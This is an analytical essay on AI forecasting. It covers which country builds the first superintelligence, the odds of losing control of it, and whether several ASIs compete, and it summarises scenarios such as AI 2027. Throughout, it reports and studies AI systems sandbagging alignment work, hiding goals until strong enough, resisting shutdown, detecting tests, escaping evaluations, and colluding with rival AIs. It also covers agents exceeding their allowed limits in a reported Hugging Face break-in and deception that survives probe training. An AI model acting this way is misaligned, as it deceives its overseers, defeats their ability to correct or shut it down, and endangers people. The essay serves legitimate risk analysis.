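If OpenAI trained the first superintelligence in Abu Dhabi, on chips that G42 owns, it would count as American-led as long as OpenAI kept control. But the UAE would have troops outside the building, and it might demand a say in what the system does. If the UAE took the system by force and could control it, none of the four labels would fit neatly, because an American company would have built the system, a third country would be in charge, and the system wouldn't be misaligned.

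Britain has the same problem with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A reader of Forethought's article points out that DeepMind is still a British-registered company, so the British government has drastic options for taking it over. The government could perhaps take the company and some of its staff, but most of the chips DeepMind uses are presumably in Google's American data centres, and Alphabet could cut off access within minutes. So a takeover would work better as a threat than as a way to get a working superintelligence.

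Small chances of this kind still matter because the other-country total is small. Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet a 33% chance of building the first AGI. If Britain had a 3% chance of ending up in control of Alphabet's system, about one percentage point would move from the American-led outcome to the other-country one.

### How much the small percentages are worth

One percentage point could be a large part of other countries' total share, but nobody knows how large, because no forecast covered so far estimates the chance that a third country builds the first superintelligence and keeps control of it. The usual figures are what remains after the named options are counted. Metaculus's 10.5% for "Other", for instance, also covers Chinese developers and smaller American ones.

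If China accounts for half of that share and American companies for a third, less than 2% is left for the rest of the world. If each accounts for a quarter, more than 5% is left. Nothing in the forecast supports one split over the other. The Manifold market that does name third countries is about economic growth.

Small probabilities are also hard for a market to correct, because a trader who thinks a 3% option should be at 1% can make very little money by betting against it and may have to wait years to collect. The evidence on chips, laboratories and politics is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 4%, but it seems to support a figure in the low single digits, mostly because every route to a superintelligence led by another country needs several unlikely things to happen together.

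### What these countries could do instead

Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, and most of the advice they get is about bargaining with whoever does. *Diplomacy during AI takeoff*, a forum essay, describes "ASI-proof alliances" with the country likeliest to come first. An ally could ask for four kinds of protection:

- The leader builds respect for the ally's sovereignty into its superintelligence, and the ally inspects the work.
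- The ally gets access to every frontier system the leader produces, so the gap in power never becomes enormous.
- The ally can see the instructions the leader gives its superintelligence, and veto dangerous ones.
- The leader simply likes the ally enough to spare it, which gives countries a reason to flatter the likely winner.

The first three require experts who can tell whether the leader is cheating, so the essay suggests many countries will start by setting up AI safety institutes.

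The UAE has already sided with the United States. Its ambassador to Washington said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes committing to one superpower as the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. Forethought suggests that American allies keep China as a credible alternative, because an ally that can't leave has little bargaining power. It also suggests that allies host data centres, invest in AI companies and, much later, demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access.

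All these bargains get weaker as the leader pulls ahead, because a promise made before superintelligence gives other countries little protection if the leader can later break it without consequences. Forethought suggests having the superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently handing some military and political power to an AI. Allies would find this arrangement hard to verify, and Americans might well think it insane.

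The broadest form of alliance is a single global project that moves at a pace most countries accept. The essay on diplomacy estimates the risk of human extinction at about 5% with such a project and about 70% without it, but calls agreement between governments unlikely. It gives no calculation for either figure. If the 70% figure is even roughly right, a middle power has more to fear from the leading country losing control of its superintelligence than from that country using it.

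## How likely the first superintelligence is to escape human control

Each country's odds depend on whether it builds the first superintelligence and whether it then keeps control of it. Forecasts of who will build it first cover only the first of these. Published estimates of the chance of losing control, or something similar, run from 1% to 99.99%. The range is wide partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different things. Some estimate the chance of an AI takeover, others human extinction, and others any AI disaster that kills a large share of the world's population.

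### What has to go wrong

Forecasters often split the event into steps and estimate each one. Three steps cover most of what matters here:

P(AI takeover) = P(the system has goals its makers didn't intend) × P(they fail to notice or correct this, given those goals) × P(the system acts on its goals successfully, given both)

Katzke and Futerman say an AI could end up with the wrong goals in two ways. Its developers might fail to specify what they want, or they might specify it well and still train a system that learns something slightly different. Even a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous in a very capable system, because more power helps with almost any goal.

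In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that values like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible values, and that many current AIs already cheat at tasks to earn a reward. But he finds today's language models surprisingly friendly. They seem to understand human values well enough that developers can use an AI's judgement to train a model to behave well. He also takes some comfort from research on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to misbehave in one narrow way start misbehaving in many others. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, so developers might not have to teach a model every detail of human values.

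In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, says he doubts that developers would find out in time if an AI system's goals were wrong. A misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so its developers can't rely on seeing a failure and then fixing it. They will also change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and redo a training run more than once. Safety measures could also take time or computing power. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a few months of alignment work won't be enough, and that it will probably take more than a year.

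Alexander is more hopeful about a slower path, in which a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, work on the problem for a few years. He thinks something like this could happen without a long delay, provided that an AI that can solve the alignment problem arrives before one that could overpower humanity. Developers could then run millions of copies of the first AI to make the second one safe.

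This plan fails if the AIs doing the research are misaligned and deliberately do bad work, which is called sandbagging. Alexander thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to solve the alignment problem for itself while giving its developers a convincing fake solution. The developers might catch it by examining its internal workings or by offering another AI a reward for exposing the fake.

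Finally, the system's attempt to escape has to succeed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. A superintelligence would presumably be good at all of these. This requirement therefore lowers the overall probability of escape much less for a superintelligence than for a weaker system, unless the builder keeps it isolated.

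An ASI also counts as misaligned here if its builders can't correct its unintended goals, even if it never takes over. Even an accurate estimate of the chance of a takeover is therefore slightly too low for the misaligned outcome.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Every extra step in an argument lowers the total probability. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%, although a forecaster who says 50% at every step may feel generous to the pessimists. Small changes to the probability of each step can also change the total a lot. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum author reports that his estimate of P(doom), the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. In an argument with eleven steps, raising the average probability per step from about 73.5% to about 85% would produce that roughly fivefold increase.

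Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster treats connected steps as independent. The difficulty of alignment affects all three steps. If alignment is hard, AIs are more likely to have the wrong goals, and developers are less likely to notice or correct them. The invented numbers below assume alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average |
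|---|---|---|---|
| The system has unintended goals | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Its makers fail to notice or correct them | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| It acts on them successfully | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| All three happen | 57.6% | 0.8% | 29.2% |

A forecaster who estimates each step separately and multiplies the averages gets 50% × 50% × 60%, or 15%. The right answer is 29%, because the steps are related. If the system turns out to have unintended goals, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that its makers fail to correct them rises from 50% to 74%. The formula works only if the forecaster updates the later steps in this way.

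The steps could also be connected in a way that lowers the total. A clumsy misaligned AI might cause an early disaster that frightens people into taking more care. Alexander estimates a 50% chance that, before AI becomes unstoppable, a disaster or near-disaster will scare people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism.

Splitting the problem into parts still leaves the inputs imprecise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in a footnote to his long report on the risk from power-seeking AI that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

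### Estimates of a takeover

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong track records. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, eleven of its members jointly estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first. Their individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

The group combined its members' forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For forecasts of 3% and 91.5%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 37%, whereas an ordinary average gives 47%. The group also calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five members who, before joining, hadn't been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. Members' backgrounds therefore seem to matter a good deal.

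The 25% estimate accounts for the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough to take over. The same forecasters gave an 81% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. Assuming a takeover requires transformative AI, the chance of a takeover if such AI arrives is 25/81, or about 31%.

But the question covers every AI built this century, not just the first superintelligence. If five successive generations of AI each had a 5% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. So if the group was otherwise right, the risk from the first superintelligence alone is probably somewhat below 31%.

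Alexander's figures are more recent. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies worked on safety only as much as normal commercial incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs to pass this point would want to eliminate humanity. Companies currently do more than that, so his actual estimate is 20%.

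If the first AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that it permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. His total for very bad outcomes is therefore 20% + (80% × 30%), or 44%. The extra 24 points include partly misaligned AIs, dictators with obedient AIs, nuclear war and engineered diseases. If partly misaligned AIs account for a quarter of those points, which is a guess, his estimate for the misaligned outcome would be about 26%.

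He doesn't claim much confidence in any of this. He says he doesn't understand alignment techniques well enough to know all their flaws, and that most researchers who do are more pessimistic than he is.

A much higher figure associated with *AI 2027*, 70%, is Kokotajlo's own estimate, from a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. As Hamamoto explains in *Don't misread what the 70% means* (2026), it covers any very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. The episode's title gives AI a 70% chance of "going horribly wrong", which many people took to mean human extinction, but Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview to say that extinction is only one of the possibilities. Hamamoto runs a business column for a company that sells AI services and worked from a public transcript, but his reading fits Kokotajlo's later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, in which Kokotajlo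 said it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AIs would turn on us.

Alexander and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in one of the two endings. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than three, so the 70% isn't a view shared by everyone who wrote it. Kokotajlo recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, but even then he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

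Axios lists other public estimates of the probability of AI doom. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They don't all mean the same thing by doom, and Hinton says that anyone who offers a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

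Three estimates therefore come closest to the chance of losing control of the first ASI if somebody builds one: Alexander's 20–26%, Samotsvety's 31% or a little less, and Kokotajlo's 70%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence around 2029, so his figure probably includes only a small allowance for the possibility that nobody builds it. All three estimates come from people who chose to think about AI risk, and people who find the idea silly rarely publish careful estimates.

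### Estimates of extinction and mass death

In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. On a related question, the median estimate from 41 forecasters was that 8.79 billion people will be alive at that point, so they don't seem to expect mass death.

The wording could explain much of the gap between this estimate and those of Alexander and Samotsvety. For humans to be extinct in time, somebody has to build a superintelligence soon after AGI, and it has to take over, kill everyone, and finish within the five years. Suppose a forecaster gives these four steps probabilities of 60%, 20%, 25% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones happen. The chance of extinction in time is then 1.5%, even though this forecaster thinks a superintelligence has a one in five chance of taking over.

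The scoring rules may lower the number further, because a forecaster who said 1% would lose no points if humanity died out. This could make forecasters careless about the question, although most of them probably aren't thinking about their scores when they consider extinction.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt concludes that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but seems unlikely to cause extinction. He roughly guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, averaged across possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He expects survivors partly because a superintelligence would need very few of its resources to keep some humans alive, so it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and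 says that moderate disagreements about the numbers shouldn't change what people do.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) also supports the view that an extinction forecast is a poor substitute for a forecast about control. Freitas-Groff collected sets of past events that an AI takeover might resemble and worked out how often they had happened. The share of the world that AGI could be expected to control was much larger than the chance of human extinction. He describes the exercise as rough, and choosing which past events resemble something unprecedented depends heavily on judgement.

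A third kind of question is about deaths from AI, whoever controls it. In a survey from May and June 2026, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%.

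In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which is fairly close to superintelligence, so the 10% is the most relevant of these figures. But it isn't an estimate of loss of control. It includes deaths from AI-designed weapons that humans deliberately use, and it leaves out a takeover in which most people survive, so it could be higher or lower than the same experts' estimate of a takeover.

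The median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the causes. An AI can cause such an event without goals of its own, so this number is weak evidence about superintelligence.

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

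People who work on these risks give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The organisers had invited people already concerned about such risks, and one critic pointed out that many also belonged to the same intellectual circle. Respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. Some wouldn't count a future in which AIs are in charge but human preferences still have a major influence.

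| Source | Date | Event | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 11 | 25% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 1 | 20% |
| Hamamoto (on Kokotajlo) | July 2026 | A very large catastrophe in which AI takes control | 1 | 70% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 168 | 1% |
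| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | – | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as extinction | 2,778 | 38–51% of researchers gave at least 10% |

Better wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar reports that the experts gave higher estimates on most questions, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

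The superforecasters may have seen less risk than the experts partly because they expected powerful AI later. Their median date for an AI that could pass a demanding set of tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. Forecasters who expect AI later will usually see less risk from it this century, even if they agree with others about how dangerous it would be once it existed. Both dates now look late compared with Metaculus's median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, although the tests aren't identical.

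### Whether the builder's nationality matters

American and Chinese builders might not be equally likely to lose control of a superintelligence, mainly because one of them could have more time to be careful. The risk might therefore need a separate estimate for each country.

A project with a rival just behind it can't easily stop to fix a problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race encourages states to move resources from control research to making AI more capable, and to choose faster but riskier methods. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the extremely fast progress needed to make superintelligence decisive would also make it hardest to control. Control methods that work on one generation of AI might fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

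A rational government might accept the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Suppose Washington thinks that if it builds one, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as the disaster. Washington will then build the superintelligence, because 10% is the smaller risk. In *AI 2027*, researchers at the leading American company catch their AI lying to them, but the company is under pressure to continue because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

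Alexander roughly estimates that the chance of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of compute than with a mediocre team that the company treats as an afterthought. As an illustration, suppose that a builder loses control 20% of the time with a long lead and 40% with a short one. Suppose also that an American builder has a long lead half the time and a Chinese builder only a tenth of the time, because China is starting from behind. The American builder then has a 30% chance of losing control and the Chinese builder 38%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the length of the lead, since both countries are equally careful in this example. A third country would presumably be in China's position or a worse one.

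Many people also expect Chinese developers to be less careful. Most research on misaligned AI has come from Western countries, so a Chinese project might have fewer people who understand the problem. But if China took the lead, it would probably have done so by merging its companies' work into one state project. That project wouldn't have domestic rivals, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, so it might have more time for safety work, although the state could just as well choose to go faster.

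Chinese officials warn about losing control of AI but refuse to slow down. Their statements don't show how carefully a Chinese laboratory would test a system close to superintelligence. American companies don't set a very high standard, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

China's chance of coming first is highest if takeoff is slow. Everyone would then have had longer to prepare, so the Chinese projects that do win the race might be safer than average. This could cancel some or all of the eight points in the example.

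The two countries' risks are also connected. A Chinese project that steals an American model gets its hidden flaws along with its abilities, and one that distils an American model may pick up some of both. Kokotajlo says Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If so, methods that fail to keep American AI under control will probably fail in China too.

Some people who have compared the United States and China think that either would face an extremely high risk if superintelligence arrived soon, and that speed matters much more than nationality. That seems right for the chance of losing control, because the arguments for a national difference are mostly about how much time the builder has. A difference of five or ten percentage points in either direction is plausible, but nothing published so far justifies a larger one.

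### What the models of 2026 suggest

Until recently, most arguments about misaligned AI relied on theory, but now there are incidents to learn from. According to Hamamoto, roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face break-in coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Even if none of them was seeking power, they went beyond what their developers had allowed, which is evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within limits.

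The break-in is weaker evidence that the developers of a superintelligence would fail to notice. People found out about it, and OpenAI can now try to prevent another one. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't keep fixing each failure as it appears. He answered that the failures that matter most might not appear until it is too late. That could happen if a system, instead of breaking the rules openly, followed them until it was strong enough not to.

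Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering is more worrying. Hamamoto's company notes that the filing's risk factors include models that resist being shut down, models that recognise when they are being tested, and an incident in which models left an evaluation and reached real systems. If a model can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well afterwards. But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, so the filing doesn't show how often these things happen or how serious Anthropic thinks they are.

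The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, before the break-in, judged that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios adds that experts generally agree that today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. This is reassuring about today's models but much less so about an ASI, because the judgement rests largely on what the models can't yet do, and a superintelligence would by definition be able to do far more. The risk ratings that developers publish for their own models have the same limitation. A low rating may mean that a model has good goals, or only that it is too weak to do much harm with bad ones.

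Specialists disagree about how alignment research is going. Some attendees at the February summit thought researchers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Others thought current models are still misaligned in ways that would be disastrous if they were more capable. They also disagreed about whether having AI do the alignment research is a real plan or just a hope. On average, attendees slightly favoured spending less effort on misaligned AI, but this came mostly from people who expect AGI later. Many wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, so they may have thought this risk was neglected rather than that misalignment had become unlikely.

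Alexander expects researchers to get good at building probes, tools that look inside a model for signs of deception. He thinks developers will then be tempted to train their models until the probes stop finding anything. This will sometimes remove the deception and sometimes teach the model to hide it better. In the scenario he considers most likely, probes overcome the deception with help from other techniques, but he says the opposite could easily happen.

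How far this evidence should move a forecast depends on how much more or less likely it is if developers lose control of ASI than if they keep it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and decides that incidents like the break-in are twice as likely in a world where developers eventually lose control. The odds become 2 to 3, which is 40%. If the incidents are only 1.2 times as likely there, because careless testing happens in almost any world, the estimate rises to just 29%. Friendly chatbots and better probes lower the estimate, because they are more likely in a world where developers keep control. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, controlled or uncontrolled, so these ratios are guesses, and people who began 2026 at 5% or at 70% have had little reason to move closer together.

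## One superintelligence or several at the same time

Another laboratory may finish its own ASI soon after the first appears, whether or not the first builder has kept control. The two ASIs count as competing if neither can overrule the other. Some forecasters think competing ASIs are improbable because they expect the first ASI to bring a decisive strategic advantage before a rival is ready.

### How a few months could decide it

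The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast research is moving. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in August 2027. By then, OpenBrain's AI systems make its research on algorithms 25 times as fast as people could alone. At that rate, OpenBrain makes about four years of ordinary progress in two months. DeepCent's systems speed up its research only tenfold, so it is also falling further behind.

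A lead becomes more valuable if recursive self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Each doubling of the AI's ability then takes less time than the one before. If the difficulty grows faster, each doubling takes longer. The table shows both cases for a leader and a rival six months behind it. The rates are invented, and the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

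| | Each doubling takes 30% less time than the last | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Time the leader needs for ten doublings | 19 months | 96 months |
| Doublings the rival has finished by then | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Leader's ability, compared with the rival's | Over 100 times | 1.3 times |

The rival is six months behind in both columns, but the leader's AI is overwhelmingly better only in the first. *AI 2027* predicts something closer to the first column. It concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, leaving its rivals to choose between a deal, a war and what amounts to surrender.

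Mateusz doubts that anyone can rely on this. Nobody knows what conditions would start such a process, where it would stop, or whether it could produce a decisive advantage soon enough to matter. His doubts are a good reason not to treat the first column as settled, though they don't show that the second is right.

### When a rival arrives in time

Whether two ASIs coexist depends on two lengths of time. One is the rival's lag at the moment the first ASI appears. The other is how long the first ASI then needs before it can stop its rivals, for example by disabling their data centres or by making resistance hopeless. The condition is:

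competing ASIs exist if the rival's lag < the time the first ASI needs

In an example with invented inputs, the lag is 3, 6 or 12 months and the first ASI needs 2, 9 or 24 months. The three values for each are equally likely, and the lag does not affect the time needed.

| Rival's lag | First ASI needs 2 months | First ASI needs 9 months | First ASI needs 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One ASI | Competing ASIs | Competing ASIs |
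| 6 months | One ASI | Competing ASIs | Competing ASIs |
| 12 months | One ASI | One ASI | Competing ASIs |

The ASIs coexist in five of the nine cases, or 56%. If the first ASI needs only 1, 2 or 4 months to gain power, they coexist in one case, or 11%, when the rival is three months behind and the leader needs four. The leads are the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly the first ASI gains power.

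Lag and needed time probably aren't independent. A slow takeoff gives rivals longer to copy the leader's methods, and it presumably also means the first ASI gains power more slowly. Both effects make coexistence more likely. A fast takeoff makes it less likely, so the odds may depend even more on takeoff speed than the example suggests.

China's lag, which most estimates put at several months today, could change during a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent moves at half the pace of its American rival OpenBrain, mostly because it has less compute. If a rival started two months behind and moved at half the leader's speed throughout a nine-month takeoff, it would reach superintelligence eleven months after the leader. Theft or leaked ideas could shorten that gap.

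The nearest rival may be another American company. If both companies built an ASI, the two ASIs would count as competing if neither could overrule the other. If the second company is only one month behind, the ASIs coexist in all three cases with the longer needed times and in two of the three with the shorter ones. A forecaster who thinks a Chinese ASI will arrive too late could therefore still expect several ASIs, unless the US government merges the American projects first.

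### How fast takeoff might be

The 2026 median forecast on Metaculus is 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, but the middle half of the distribution runs from 8.45 to 117 months. At the short end, a company six months behind might well be unable to catch up. At the long end, several companies could overtake each other more than once.

*AI 2027* is near the fast end of the range of forecasts. It predicts an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in March 2027, one that can do all AI research in August, one vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December, nine months after the first milestone. Some of the difference from Metaculus's median is probably because Metaculus counts from weak AGI, which might come well before the superhuman coder.

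To get these dates, *AI 2027* first estimates how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortens each step by its estimate of how much AI would speed up the work. The dates depend heavily on the estimated speed-up. In the scenario's summary, it rises from 25-fold to 250-fold between the second and third milestones. That step takes three months, which at those speeds equals between 6 and 62 years of ordinary research on algorithms. If the speed-ups were a fifth as large, the same step would take 15 months.

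*AI 2027* said the events it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so a year's worth of them might take anywhere from two and a half months to five years. In early 2026 the group behind the scenario still called a fast takeoff "highly plausible". In July, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, contrasted a careful path lasting perhaps a decade with the "really scary status quo", in which development takes "just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

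These figures measure only the time it takes to reach superintelligence. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long the first ASI would then need to stop its rivals. Scott Alexander's forecasts give a rough hint, with medians about six years apart for AI that is obviously smarter than human geniuses and AI that could advance technology by a century in one year. If the first ASI needed about that long, every rival in the nine-case example would reach superintelligence before being stopped. But an ASI might be able to wreck other companies' training runs long before it could do a century's worth of research.

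Metaculus's forecast also suggests a slow start. Its 35 forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.41% a year five years after AGI, a rate that would double it in about ten years. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about one year. If Metaculus is closer to the truth, the first ASI would probably need years to build enough industry to overpower a major country, and would have to rely on hacking and persuasion in the meantime.

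### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Both endings of the scenario start in October 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain have found evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee at the American company OpenBrain votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by December 2027. DeepCent-2, built by the Chinese company DeepCent, is mildly superhuman in early 2028 and also misaligned. Each AI tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let the AIs build robots and weapons.

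In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which America and China will replace both of them with a new system, Consensus-1. The AIs design it together, supposedly to help both countries flourish, but it serves the two AIs' goals instead. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and goes back to a weaker system that its researchers can monitor. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the United States and China are level. But Washington has merged the leading American companies' projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute and five times as much as DeepCent. In April 2028, OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that seems to be aligned. By June, DeepCent-2 is superhuman at everything and still misaligned.

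In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray China, admitting to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about the country. Safer-4 is more powerful, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but Beijing hears only about a peace treaty. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the superintelligences have planned for years.

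Neither AI trusts the other, so the deal has to be self-enforcing. The two countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. A country that broke the agreement when 30% of its chips were new would have to fight the AI running on those chips as well as the AI running on the other country's. Once most chips on both sides are new, anyone who wants to attack has to win something like a civil war first.

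Both endings of AI 2027, the best-known scenario about a race to superintelligence, contain competing ASIs, and the winner doesn't simply defeat the loser in either. DeepCent-2 reaches superhuman ability within a few months of its rival, and the American side never finds a safe way to get rid of it. The race ending counts as misaligned because OpenBrain loses control of the first ASI, while the slowdown ending counts as American-led even though the second ASI is misaligned.

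However, the competition in *AI 2027* is over in about two years in the race ending and within months of the deal in the slowdown ending. The scenario has two ASIs that agree to become one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AGI controls everything with one in which several settle into a "stable-ish equilibrium". A forecast of how likely competing ASIs are should therefore specify how long they have to coexist, since the probability could be much higher for "at least a month" than for "at least ten years".

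In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by a member of the same team, a four-month lead is by contrast enough for the Chinese ASI to defeat the United States. One likely reason is that this ASI appears in 2035, when it can take command of nearly a billion robots, whereas the one in *AI 2027* has to start by converting car factories. If that is right, a late ASI might need less time to stop its rivals than an early one. Slower progress is usually expected to lead to several ASIs, and this would partly offset that effect.

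### When several companies are close together

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to the project's original story. The race is closer, with two other American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind.

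Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's AI, which becomes Deep-2. The American president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and transfers most of the company's compute to Elaris Labs, whose AI, Elara-3, looks more trustworthy. But Agent-4 has already escaped to servers around the world. It publishes its own weights and contacts dozens of governments, offering to protect them from American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it.

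By December 2027, Iran has attacked an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China are threatening a nuclear response if the United States doesn't stop. The three AIs then make a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

The misaligned AIs get three quarters although they are the weaker side and estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They fear destruction much less than humans do, and Elara-3 would rather have a small share than risk a war that could kill enormous numbers of people. A stronger ASI therefore can't always overrule a weaker one. If the stronger one cares about people and the weaker one doesn't, the weaker one can bargain by threatening damage.

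None of the three AIs in this scenario is superintelligent yet, so it isn't strictly about competing ASIs. The deal forces countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months, because Elara-3 could otherwise become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two. The scenario therefore supports the view that a true ASI would need little time to stop its rivals. Several AIs remain in competition only because they agree to stop before any of them becomes superintelligent.

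Kokotajlo says in his comments that the events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic to him. He takes the sequence seriously anyway, because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AIs. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and kept it intact largely because that was easier to model. He tried other endings before arriving at another Consensus-1, and he doesn't know whether this reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

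A close race also affects the chance that at least one ASI is under control. If three companies each build an ASI, and each independently has a 30% chance of losing control, there is a 34% chance that all three ASIs are under control, a 63% chance that only one or two are, and a 3% chance that none is. The companies use similar methods, so their failures would probably be correlated, which would make a mixed outcome less likely.

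If some of the AIs are aligned and others are misaligned, it isn't obvious which side would win. Humans would presumably help the aligned AIs if they could identify them, and an aligned AI doesn't have to keep a false story consistent. But a misaligned AI can break laws, act without permission and deploy weapons that are easier to use than to defend against. The scenario's author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won given more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

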